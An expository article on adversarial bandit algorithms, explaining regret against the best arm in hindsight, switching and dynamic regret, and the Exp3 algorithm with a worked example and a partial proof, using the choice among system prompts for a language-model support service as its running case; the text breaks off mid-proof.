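# Adversarial bandits: regret against the best arm in hindsight, and its use in choosing among prompts

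## The repeated choice among prompts, and the terms it needs

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, in which each choice earns a score and reveals only the chosen option's score. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to decide which one to play with each coin. William Thompson took up the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the machines are treatments and each coin is a patient (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). An adversarial bandit problem assumes nothing about how the scores arise, except that they stay within known limits.

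People who build services on language models now face the same kind of choice. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called a prompt. The system prompt is the part that the operator writes once and that applies to every conversation. Real Python's *system prompt*, a glossary entry for programmers, describes it as a block of instructions that takes priority over what users type and sets the assistant's role, goals, limits and style.

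Suppose a company answers customer requests with a language model and has written 8 candidate system prompts. 10,000 requests arrive one at a time. For each request, a program picks a prompt, the model answers under that prompt, and the company then learns whether the request was resolved. The company wants to resolve as many requests as possible, but it can't tell which prompt is best just by reading them. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, give three reasons: a model's output depends heavily on the prompt, the model behaves as a black box, and every query costs something. They treat the prompt variants as the options in a bandit problem.

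### Rounds, arms, rewards

Each option is called an *arm*, after the lever of the slot machine. The number of arms is K, here 8. A *round* is one request with its answer and result, and the *horizon* T is the number of rounds, here 10,000. The *learner* is the program that chooses an arm in each round. The *reward* is the score of a choice, between 0 and 1. In the example it is 1 if the request is resolved and 0 if not, though a company could also give 0.5 for a request that is half resolved. The *loss* is 1 minus the reward, so with the example's scoring the total loss is the number of unresolved requests.

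It helps to picture all the rewards in one table, with a row for each request and a column for each prompt. Each entry is the reward that the prompt would have earned on that request. The first four rows might look like this:

| Request | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | Prompt used | Reward seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | P3 | 1 |
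| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | P5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | P3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | P8 | 0 |

The table has 80,000 entries. The learner sees 10,000 of them, one per row, and never finds out that five other prompts would have resolved request 3. This is *bandit feedback*. Under *full information*, the learner would see the entire row after each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows how the feedback depends on the application. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns only about that headline. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can see in the evening how every other stock changed that day, which is full information. A shop setting a price gets feedback between these two extremes, since a customer who buys at 10 dollars would also have bought at 8.

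The company could pay for eight answers to every request to get closer to full information. This works if a program can score the answers without showing them to anyone, but not if the score depends on the customer's reaction, because the customer receives only one answer.

### What counts as resolved

The reward has to come from a *grader*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for the logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance, and describes three types. Code-based graders, such as a text match or a database lookup, are fast and cheap but mark valid answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Model-based graders use a second language model to score the answer against written criteria. They can handle open-ended text, but they can give different verdicts on the same answer and need checking against human judgment. Human graders are the standard for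 the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

The distinction matters more when testing an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a booking system or a refund function and reading the results until it has finished the task. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, and its tests for a support agent include checking whether the ticket is actually resolved. It also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with the software around it. An arm can therefore be a whole agent policy, meaning a fixed combination of model, instructions and tools, as long as the list of candidates stays the same during the run.

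The learner tries to increase the score the grader returns. If the grader accepts polite non-answers as resolved, the prompt that produces the most of them is the best arm, and a mathematical guarantee about reward still holds for that score.

### Trying prompts and using them

The learner has to use the same 10,000 requests both to try the prompts and to favour the good ones. It has to try them because it sees a prompt's results only when it uses that prompt, and it has to favour the good ones because customers are served worse by a poor prompt. The literature calls the first task exploration and the second exploitation.

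Suppose one prompt resolves 70% of requests and the other seven resolve 60% each. Over 10,000 requests, using the best prompt throughout would resolve about 7,000, and splitting the requests evenly among all eight would resolve about 6,125. An obvious plan, which Slivkins calls explore-first, is to test every prompt the same number of times and then use the one that did best for the remaining requests. This plan requires choosing how long the test should be.

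| Trials per prompt | Requests used by the test | Expected resolutions given up in the test | Chance that some worse prompt beats the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 7 | about 61% |
| 100 | 800 | 70 | about 24% |
| 500 | 4,000 | 350 | under 1% |

The short test uses few requests, but it is more likely than not to rank a worse prompt above the best one. Using a worse prompt for the remaining 9,920 requests would mean about 990 fewer resolutions. The long test almost always finds the best prompt, but it uses 40% of the requests. Slivkins then describes methods that spread the trials over the whole run, for example by picking a random prompt in a small and shrinking share of the rounds and the best prompt so far in the rest.

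### Fixed rates, or any sequence at all

The figures in that table assume that the 70% and the 60% stay the same for all 10,000 requests. This setting is called the *stochastic* bandit. Each arm has a fixed but unknown reward distribution, and each use of the arm draws a reward from it, independently of all earlier draws. When rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of success determines the distribution, so eight numbers, one per arm, describe the entire problem. Even with these chances fixed, the same prompt can succeed on one request and fail on the next, and a language model may answer the same request differently on two runs.

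Suppose the success rates do change. The test gave each prompt 100 trials, the 70% prompt won, and at request 3,000 its rate falls to 40% while the others stay at 60%. A learner that committed to the winner after the test resolves about 2,800 of the last 7,000 requests, where any other prompt would have resolved about 4,200. Monitoring the winner could catch this decline. It is harder to catch a case where the winner holds steady and a prompt that did badly in the test later becomes much better. The learner can't detect that improvement because it has stopped using the prompt.

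The *adversarial* bandit drops the assumption that rewards come from fixed distributions. It allows any table of rewards between 0 and 1, including ones whose rates jump, drift, cycle with the day of the week, or follow no pattern. The learner's guarantee must hold for every such table, but it only ensures that the total reward will not be far below that of the single best prompt over the whole run. This shortfall is the *regret*.

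"Adversarial" here means that nothing is assumed about how the rewards are generated, and there need not be an actual adversary. Slivkins describes the rewards as arbitrary, "as if" an adversary had chosen them to fool the algorithm. Imagining an adversary is useful in proofs because a guarantee that holds for the worst possible table of rewards holds for every table, including those generated by fixed success rates. However, a learner that must be ready for anything keeps sending requests to prompts that a learner sure of fixed rates would have dropped, and those requests are wasted if the rates really are fixed. Slivkins also lists models between the fixed-rate and fully adversarial ones, in which the adversary is constrained. For example, each arm's reward may change only a few times, or only a little from one round to the next.

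Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced the model in this form in *Gambling in a rigged casino*. They replaced the well-behaved random payoffs of earlier work with payoffs completely controlled by an opponent. Their motivating case was a computer network in which a sender chooses among several routes for each packet and sees only how well the chosen route performed. Network traffic need not follow a fixed distribution, and they argued that the right statistical assumptions may be difficult or impossible to determine. They assumed only that rewards lie in a bounded range.

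If the player follows a predictable rule, the opponent can assign a reward of 0 to the arm the player is about to pick and 1 to all the others. Auer and colleagues avoided this by having the player choose at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have done well. They proved that the regret then grows no faster than the order of T^(2/3). The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), improved the bound to the order of √T, up to a logarithmic factor. For T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100, before constants and the factor for the number of arms.

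Game theorists had worked on this earlier, though no one had noticed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the work back to James Hannan's 1957 study of playing a known game repeatedly, and to a 1968 paper by Baños on a repeated game in which the player sees only their own payoffs. Baños's problem is mathematically the same as the adversarial bandit. The 1995 group rediscovered it and connected it to slot machines.

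### Why a prompt's score moves

This matters for prompts only if their success rates change. They can change in at least three ways without an opponent.

The mix of requests changes. Say prompt A resolves 90% of billing questions and 50% of technical ones, while prompt B resolves 70% of both. In a month when 80% of the requests are about billing, A resolves 82% overall and B 70%. After a faulty product release the proportions flip, and A drops to 58% while B stays at 70%. Neither prompt has changed, nor has the model, and yet the better one is now the worse one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the standard name for such a shift in inputs, data drift, and sets it apart from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the company rewrote its refund policy. (A learner that could read each request before choosing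 would send billing questions to A and technical ones to B. That is a different problem, the contextual bandit.)

Most companies rent their language model over the internet and refer to it by name, but the provider can change the model behind that name. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its safety policies and the systems that serve it without changing the address to which customers send requests. Customers may then see lower accuracy, refusals of requests that used to go through, or output that other software can no longer read. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where the provider replaces or withdraws the model.

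Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that they also asked the same version again and its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so randomness is a poor explanation for large changes. It also cites a more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had not changed.

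Sometimes the product around a model changes while the model stays the same. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, this lowered the quality of the code, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. It was one of several changes that reached different groups of users on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like an inconsistent decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. A customer choosing among prompts would have had even less evidence. There is no reason to expect such a change to affect all 8 prompts equally, so their ranking may change too. For example, a prompt that already asks for brevity may suffer more from a second instruction to be brief.

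Finally, the agent's own situation changes as it works. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that make a long series of decisions, such as repeated attempts to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The same prompt tends to score higher late in the run than it would have at the start, because the agent has more past results to build on. A learner that compares plain averages will therefore overrate prompts that were used late. The paper uses adversarial bandits for this reason.

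*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a stronger version, a system that writes research software and picks among 17 families of prompts at each step. Its designers set the selection rule by hand, so the system doesn't learn as a bandit would. But they observe that rewards shift during a run because the prompts rewrite the workspace on which they are scored.

In the customer-service example, this last kind of movement is absent as long as the handling of one request has no effect on later ones. It appears once the agent keeps notes from one customer to the next, or once a customer who got a bad answer writes in again and is harder to help. The rewards in row 5,000 then depend on which prompts the learner used before, so nobody could have written the table down in advance. Auer and colleagues allowed for this in 1995 by defining the adversary as a rule that maps the history of play to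 the next row of rewards. They called it *oblivious* in the special case where the row depends only on the round.

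## Choosing the benchmark: the best fixed arm in hindsight

The formula for regret uses the column totals of the previous section's table of rewards. G(i) is the total of column i, which is what prompt i would have earned over the whole run, and G(learner) is the learner's own total. The best fixed arm in hindsight is the prompt whose column has the largest total. Nobody can name it before the run ends, and under bandit feedback nobody can be sure of it afterwards either, because 70,000 of the table's 80,000 entries stay hidden.

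### Three versions of regret

The *realised regret* of a single run is

R = max_i G(i) − G(learner),

where max_i means the largest value over the K arms. It can be negative, because the learner may change arms during the run and the comparator may not.

A learner that chooses at random gets a different R each time, even on the same table. The *expected regret* averages over these runs:

E[R] = E[ max_i G(i) − G(learner) ].

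The *pseudo-regret* takes the average first and the maximum second:

max_i E[ G(i) − G(learner) ].

The pseudo-regret is the largest average shortfall against any single arm, with each average taken over all runs. The expected regret measures the shortfall in each run against the best arm for that run, then averages over runs. The pseudo-regret is never above the expected regret, because the largest average can't exceed the average of the largest values. If the adversary fixes one reward table in advance, each arm's total is the same in every run, so the same arm is always best and the two quantities are equal. They can differ when the table is random or when rewards depend on earlier choices.

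Suppose each of 8 prompts resolves 60% of 10,000 requests on average, independently of the others. Every learner and every prompt then has an expected total of 6,000 resolutions, so the pseudo-regret is 0. But the prompts' actual totals vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 49, and the highest of the eight is on average about 70 above 6,000. The expected regret is therefore about 70 for every learner. Slivkins describes this as the difference between the best arm in hindsight and the best arm in foresight, the one a person would pick knowing only the success rates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that, for the same reason, no algorithm can in general push expected regret below the order of √T when the rates are fixed, while good algorithms hold pseudo-regret to the order of ln T. Published bounds are therefore comparable only if they bound the same kind of regret.

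When rewards depend on the learner's earlier choices, G(i) is the column total of the table those choices produced. Prompt i might have earned a different total had the learner used it from the start. Policy regret, covered in a later section, corrects for this.

A company also runs its 10,000 requests only once, so a guarantee about the average over many runs may not be very useful to it. An expected regret of 100 could mean a regret of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, ranks bounds on pseudo-regret as the weakest and easiest to prove, followed by bounds on expected regret, with bounds that hold with high probability in a single run as the strongest.

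### Why the benchmark is strong

Picking the best column with certainty requires seeing the completed table. Without seeing the completed table, a learner with a regret bound still gets close to that column's total, whatever the table contains. Jamieson, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Stochastic Bandits*, prove a bound of √(2TK ln K) for Exp3, the algorithm of the next section. In the running example, the bound is about 577. If the best prompt would have resolved 7,000 requests, the learner resolves at least 6,423 on average, whether those 7,000 successes came steadily or all in the last two months.

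The bound is sublinear in T, so the maximum average loss per request shrinks as the run gets longer, from 5.8 percentage points at 10,000 requests to 0.6 at a million.

### Why the learner has to randomise

No deterministic learner can have a sublinear bound of this kind. A deterministic learner's next choice depends only on the results it has seen, so if it receives a reward of 0 in every round, it chooses a fixed sequence of arms a(1), a(2), ..., a(T). We can then write a reward table in which row t has a 0 for arm a(t) and a 1 for every other arm. On this table, the learner follows that sequence and receives 0 in every round.

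The table contains exactly T zeros spread over K columns, an average of T/K per column. At least one column has no more zeros than the average, so its total is at least T − T/K. The regret is therefore at least

T(1 − 1/K),

which is 8,750 in the running example. A learner that uses the eight prompts in strict rotation hits this figure exactly, with 1,250 zeros in each column. A learner that tries every prompt once and then keeps the one with the best average, taking the lowest number in a tie, does worse. It uses P1 in 9,993 rounds, while any other prompt would have resolved 9,999 requests.

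*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits the impossibility result to Cover. It also points out that UCB, a standard method for fixed success rates, has no protection against this adversary because it is deterministic. UCB picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its success rate. The adversary in this proof needs no information from the run, because it can simulate the learner beforehand. The version in Jamieson and colleagues' notes uses a slightly different table and shows a regret of at least T/2 for any number of arms.

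No one is likely to build such a table deliberately to make a customer-service program fail, but a mild version can arise by accident. If a company uses its prompts in strict rotation and every eighth request comes from a partner site that sends only hard cases, one prompt gets all of that site's requests.

Random choice defeats the construction because an adversary who knows the learner's probabilities still can't know which prompt it will draw. But choosing uniformly at random isn't enough. On a table where P1 always earns 1 and the other prompts always earn 0, a uniform learner expects to earn 1,250, against 10,000 for P1, so its regret is again 8,750. The learner has to shift its probabilities towards the prompts that work while still choosing at random.

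### Why the best arm of each round is out of reach

A company might prefer a stricter benchmark, the best prompt for each request, which could change from one request to the next. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret against that benchmark.

Suppose there are two arms, and in each round a fair coin decides which one pays 1 and which pays 0. The learner chooses without knowing how the coin will land, so its expected reward is 1/2 per round under any rule.

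| Over 10,000 rounds | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Any learner | 5,000 |
| Best fixed arm in hindsight | about 5,040 |
| Best arm of each round | 10,000 |

The best fixed arm averages 5,040 rather than 5,000 because of luck, as in the example with eight equal prompts. The first arm's total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The other arm's total is 10,000 minus that, so the better total exceeds 5,000 by the size of the deviation, which averages √(T/(2π)), or about 40. The expected shortfall against the best arm of each round is 5,000, and it doubles whenever the horizon doubles. Since 5,000 is an average over all coin sequences, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least 5,000 on some sequence.

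The best fixed arm is easier to compete with than the best sequence of arms because there are far fewer fixed arms. Auer and colleagues proved that a learner can compete with the best of N given strategies at a regret of order √(KT ln N). Only K strategies use one arm throughout, so for them ln N is just ln K. There are K^T possible sequences of arms, so ln N is T ln K and the bound becomes T√(K ln K), which is more than T and therefore useless. Far fewer sequences change arms only rarely, so the best of those can serve as an intermediate benchmark.

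### Low regret with poor results

The best fixed arm is a poor standard for some tables. Suppose P1 succeeds only on odd-numbered requests, P2 succeeds only on even-numbered ones, and the other prompts never succeed. P1 and P2 would each resolve 5,000 of the 10,000 requests, and a learner that chose between them by coin toss would also resolve 5,000 on average. Its expected regret would be 0, even though it would fail on about half the requests. A program that alternated between P1 and P2, starting with P1, would resolve all 10,000 and have a regret of −5,000.

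A change in the middle of the run has a similar effect, and it is more likely in practice. In the previous section's example, prompt A resolves 82% of requests until a faulty product release and 58% afterwards, while prompt B resolves 70% throughout. If the release falls at request 5,000 and the other six prompts are always worse, the expected number of resolutions is 4,100 + 2,900 = 7,000 for A and also 7,000 for B. Using A before the release and B after it would resolve 7,600 on average, so a learner can match the best fixed prompt and still resolve 600 fewer requests than switching would.

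The benchmark also depends on the list of candidates. If all 8 prompts resolve 30% of requests, a learner with no regret resolves about 3,000. Neither the bound nor the measured regret would show that a ninth prompt could have resolved 70%. Adding prompts to the list guards against this, and a ninth arm raises the Exp3 bound only from 577 to 629.

### Switching regret

The best fixed arm becomes a stronger benchmark if the comparator may change arms a few times. *Switching regret* is the largest total that any sequence of arms with at most S changes would have earned, minus the learner's total:

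R_S = max over sequences j with at most S changes of Σ x(j(t), t) − G(learner),

where x(i, t) is the reward of arm i in round t. With S = 0 this is ordinary regret. With S = 1 the comparator in the release example earns 7,600. Auer and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002 under the name "hardness", which counts the segments of a sequence and so equals S + 1.

Exp3.S keeps a weight for each arm and raises it when the arm does well. After every round, it also gives each arm a small share of the total weight, so no weight falls below a fixed small fraction of the total. Otherwise, a prompt that had looked poor for 5,000 requests would have a weight so small that it would need a very long run of successes to recover.

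*Adversarial Bandits against Arbitrary Strategies* (Kim and Yun, 2022) derives a lower bound on regret from the ordinary bandit problem. Each of the S + 1 segments is a separate bandit problem, and regret on a segment of length n is at least of order √(Kn). If the segments are equally long, these sum to order √((S+1)KT). Exp3.S matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor if the operator sets its parameters for the right S in advance. Operators rarely know S, the number of times the best prompt will change, and without it the guarantee for Exp3.S worsens to (S+1)√(KT).

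Several later methods try to avoid needing S as an input. Bandit-over-Bandit, by Cheung and colleagues, cuts the run into blocks and uses one bandit algorithm to choose the learning rate of another for each block. Kim and Yun run several copies of a learner, each tuned to a different guess at S, under a master algorithm that chooses among them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, starts a version of Exp3.S, the main learner, at a low learning rate and uses about half the rounds to test for stretches, of many different lengths, in which some single arm beats it. Once the measured gains pass a threshold, the main learner restarts at twice the learning rate.

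| Method | Needs S in advance? | Order of switching regret | K = 8, T = 10,000, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3.S, tuned to S | yes | √((S+1)KT) | 632 |
| Exp3.S, not tuned | no | (S+1)√(KT) | 1,414 |
| Kim and Yun's simpler method | no | √(S+1) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 2,076 |
| Bandit-over-Bandit | no | K^(1/4) · T^(3/4) + √((S+1)KT) | 2,314 |
| Zhang's method | no | √((S+1)KT) | 632 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal for Zhang's method. The method reaches the best rate for every S at once against an oblivious adversary, resolving a question that Kim and Yun still called open. But the full bound has a factor of (ln T)^4, which is about 7,200 at this horizon. Even with a constant of 1 and no switches, the bound doesn't fall below T until T reaches several trillion. The algorithm may do well on shorter runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

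The restriction to oblivious adversaries is essential. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that against an adaptive adversary no learner can have the best rate for every number of changes S. A learner with the best rate against a fixed arm can be forced to have regret of order S√(KT) against sequences with S changes. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, show why with two arms. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second usually gives 0 but has short spells of giving 1. The adversary starts a spell when the learner seldom tries the second arm, and ends it as soon as the learner does. A learner that rarely tries the second arm misses whole spells, while one that tries it often loses 1/2 nearly every time and never gets to use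 a spell it has found. If the adversary had to fix the spells in advance, a spell would continue after the learner found it, and the extra reward would help make up for the losses from searching.

### Dynamic regret with a limit on change

Switching regret counts changes, however large or small they are. Another approach measures their size. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, assume that each arm has a success rate μ(i, t) in each round and that these rates may move. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with someone who always uses the arm whose current rate is highest:

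Σ max_i μ(i, t) − E[ Σ μ(A(t), t) ],

where A(t) is the arm the learner chose in round t. This is a gentler standard than the best arm of each round, since the comparator knows the rates but not how each draw will turn out. In the coin example both arms have a rate of 1/2 throughout, so dynamic regret is 0 for every learner.

Besbes and colleagues limit the total movement with a *variation budget* V. The largest change in any arm's rate at each step, summed over the run, may not exceed V. In the release example, A's rate falls by 0.24 and no other prompt's rate moves by more, so V is 0.24. Slow drift over thousands of requests can use as much of the budget as one sudden drop.

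Their method, Rexp3, runs Exp3 and restarts it from nothing at regular intervals. Long blocks give Exp3 time to learn, and short blocks limit the damage from out-of-date results. Suppose the rates move by v in total within a block of length Δ. The arm that was best at the start of the block is then never more than 2v below the current best, so staying with it costs at most 2vΔ over the block. Adding Exp3's own regret in each of the T/Δ blocks gives a total of at most

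(T/Δ) · √(2ΔK ln K) + 2ΔV.

With seven equal blocks, this is about 2,210 in the release example. Choosing Δ well gives a regret of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor in K. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method does better in the worst case. In their construction, a new arm, chosen at random, becomes slightly better in each block, but its advantage is too small for the learner to identify the arm before the block ends.

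They also simulated Rexp3 with two arms whose success rates followed opposite sine waves, repeating each setting 20,000 times for horizons between 3,000 and 40,000. With V fixed at 3, regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When V grew in proportion to T^0.9, regret grew about as fast as T, a little faster than the best achievable rate in theory, T^0.97. Regret has to grow in proportion to T only when V does too.

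### What a stronger benchmark costs

A harder benchmark comes with a larger bound on the learner's shortfall, so the guaranteed total can be lower. Here are the totals each bound guarantees in the release example, with the release at the midpoint. The million-request column assumes the same success rates. The Exp3.S figures use the constants that Auer and colleagues proved for one switch.

| Guarantee | 10,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
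|---|---|---|
| Exp3, against the best fixed arm | 7,000 − 577 = 6,423 | 700,000 − 5,768 ≈ 694,200 |
| Exp3.S, against one switch | 7,600 − 3,730 = 3,870 | 760,000 − 43,560 ≈ 716,400 |
| Exp3 with restarts, against the current best rate | 7,600 − 2,210 = 5,390 | 760,000 − 47,590 ≈ 712,400 |

At 10,000 requests the fixed-arm guarantee is the highest of the three, although its benchmark is the weakest. At a million, the guarantees against both stronger benchmarks are higher. Exp3.S can also have the higher guarantee at 10,000 requests if the change is larger. When one prompt falls from 90% to 10% at the midpoint while another rises from 10% to 90%, it guarantees 5,270, compared with 4,423 for the fixed-arm guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a learner will usually do better on ordinary data.

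The extra regret comes from additional exploration. Ignoring the number of arms, Qian and Wei put the exploration needed to compete with a fixed arm at about 1/√T of the rounds, and with a benchmark that has S changes at about √(S/T). With 10,000 requests and S = 16, that means sending 100 customers (1%) to a prompt that looks worse in the first case and 400 (4%) in the second. If no prompt ever improves, the additional 300 requests bring no benefit.

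Qian and Wei argue that there may be no real distinction between a steady environment with a few temporary disturbances and one that keeps changing, because both can produce exactly the same rewards. A company may therefore be unable to choose a benchmark by working out which kind of change it faces. For example, a prompt that fails for two days during an outage and then recovers fits both descriptions. A learner built for a steady environment keeps using the prompt through the outage, while one built for a changing environment switches away and back.

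## Running Exp3, the basic algorithm

Exp3 applies a full-information rule, which assumes the learner sees every loss, to estimates of the losses the learner didn't see. The rule is easier to understand when every loss is visible.

### Hedge: the rule for full information

Suppose the company pays for all eight answers to every request, so that it sees the whole row of the table each time. Write ℓ(i, t) for the loss of prompt i on request t, and L(i, t) for the prompt's total loss up to and including that request. *Hedge*, also called exponential weights, chooses prompt i for request t with probability

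p(i, t) = exp(−η L(i, t−1)) / Σ_j exp(−η L(j, t−1)),

where exp(x) means e^x and the sum in the denominator runs over all K prompts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The learning rate η sets how much one failure matters. With η = 0.04, a prompt with 25 more failures than another is e^(−1), or 0.37 times, as likely to get the next request. Only differences between totals count, so a request on which every prompt fails leaves the probabilities as they were.

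With η = 0, the choice stays uniform, and with a very large η, almost every request goes to the prompt with the fewest failures so far. The previous section showed that both extremes can have regret proportional to T. With η between them, Hedge favours the prompts that have done well while keeping every probability above 0.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, traces the method to Vovk and to Littlestone and Warmuth in the early 1990s. With η = √(8 ln K / T), its expected regret is at most

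√(T ln K / 2).

For 8 prompts and 10,000 requests, η is about 0.041 and the bound is 102 requests.

### Estimating the losses nobody saw

Under bandit feedback the company sees one loss per request, so it can't compute L(i, t). If it counted every unseen loss as 0, the totals would include nearly all the failures of a prompt that handles 90% of the requests but almost none of the failures of one that handles 1%, and Hedge would move requests to the rarely used prompt.

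*Importance weighting* corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm. The estimate is

ℓ̂(i, t) = ℓ(i, t) / p(i, t) if the learner chose arm i in round t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the learner has a 0.1 probability of choosing a prompt that would fail on the next request. One time in ten it uses the prompt, sees the failure and records a loss of 10, which is 1 divided by 0.1. The other nine times it records 0. The average is 1, which is the true loss.

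Exp3 is Hedge with these estimates in place of the true losses, which is also how Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, present it. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The steps are:

1. Choose a learning rate η and set an estimated total loss L̂(i) to 0 for each of the K arms.
2. Compute the probabilities p(i) = exp(−η L̂(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L̂(j)).
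3. Draw an arm at random with these probabilities and use it for the current round.
4. Observe its loss, a number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide that loss by the probability from step 2 and add the result to the arm's estimated total. Leave the other totals alone.
6. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

The program has to store only K totals. In a long run, the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent. Subtracting the smallest total from all of them before step 2 prevents this without changing any probability. Step 5 needs the probability from the moment of the draw even if the result arrives late, so the program should save that probability with the request.

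### Three rounds by hand

Take two arms and η = 0.5, a rate far too high for real use but convenient for seeing the numbers move.

| Round | Probabilities (arm 1, arm 2) | Arm drawn | Loss | Added to its total | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0.500 = 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0.269, 0.731 | 2 | 1 | 1 / 0.731 = 1.368 | 2, 1.368 |
| 3 | 0.422, 0.578 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1.368 |
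| 4 | 0.422, 0.578 | | | | |

In round 1 the learner draws arm 1, which fails. The draw had a probability of 0.5, so the failure counts double. Arm 1's weight becomes exp(−0.5 × 2) = 0.368, arm 2's stays at 1, and arm 1's share of the total weight is 0.368 / 1.368 = 0.269.

In round 2 arm 2 fails. Its weight drops to exp(−0.5 × 1.368) = 0.505, and arm 1's share rises to 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.505) = 0.422, even though the learner didn't choose arm 1 in that round. Each arm has now failed once, but arm 1 still has the smaller share. Arm 2 had a 73% chance of selection, so its failure stands for fewer unseen failures and adds only 1.368 to its estimated loss.

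In round 3, arm 2 succeeds. Dividing its loss of 0 by its probability gives 0, so no total or probability changes. In this version of Exp3, a success never directly raises an arm's total or probability, so a good arm gains probability only when the learner tries other arms and they fail.

The estimates are noisy. If the learner had drawn arm 1 again in round 2, which had a 27% chance, and the arm had failed, the failure would have added 1 / 0.269 = 3.718 to its total and cut its probability from 0.269 to 0.054. The running example uses a much lower learning rate, about 0.0072, for the reason given in the proof below. At that rate, a prompt that fails on the first request drops from a probability of 12.5% to 11.9%, and the other seven rise to 12.6% each.

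### Why the regret stays below √(2TK ln K)

This proof follows Seldin's and assumes that the adversary fixed the loss table in advance. A(t) is the arm the learner draws in round t, and k is any one arm we might compare the learner with.

Begin with the estimates. Once the draws before round t have happened, p(i, t) is just a number. The estimate ℓ̂(i, t) equals ℓ(i, t)/p(i, t) with probability p(i, t) and 0 otherwise, so its average is

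p(i, t) × ℓ(i, t)/p(i, t) = ℓ(i, t).

Arm k's estimated total loss over all rounds, L̂(k, T), equals its true total loss on average. The learner's own loss in round t, ℓ(A(t), t), exactly equals the sum Σ_i p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t), because the probability cancels in the drawn arm's term and every other term is 0.

The next step of the proof uses the sum of the weights, W(t) = Σ_i exp(−η L̂(i, t)). The sum starts at W(0) = K and shrinks with each loss the learner suffers, but it never falls below the weight of any single arm. The proof expresses both facts as inequalities and compares them.

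Since p(i, t) is arm i's share of W(t−1),

W(t)/W(t−1) = Σ_i p(i, t) exp(−η ℓ̂(i, t)).

For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Using this for each arm gives

W(t)/W(t−1) ≤ 1 − η Σ_i p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t) + (η²/2) Σ_i p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t)².

The first sum is the learner's loss in round t. Call the second one q(t). Because 1 + y ≤ exp(y) for every y,

W(t)/W(t−1) ≤ exp(−η ℓ(A(t), t) + (η²/2) q(t)).

Multiply these ratios over all T rounds. The intermediate sums cancel, which leaves

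W(T)/K ≤ exp(−η × (learner's total loss) + (η²/2) Σ_t q(t)).

In the other direction, W(T) is at least arm k's own weight, exp(−η L̂(k, T)). Put the two together, take logarithms and divide by η:

learner's total loss − L̂(k, T) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σ_t q(t).

This inequality holds in every run, but it compares the learner with arm k's estimated loss and contains q(t), which can be large. If the learner draws an arm that had probability 0.01 and the arm fails, then q(t) = 0.01 × 100² = 100.

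Averaging removes the problem. If the learner draws arm i, then q(t) = p(i, t) × (ℓ(i, t)/p(i, t))² = ℓ(i, t)²/p(i, t). That happens with probability p(i, t), so the average of q(t) is

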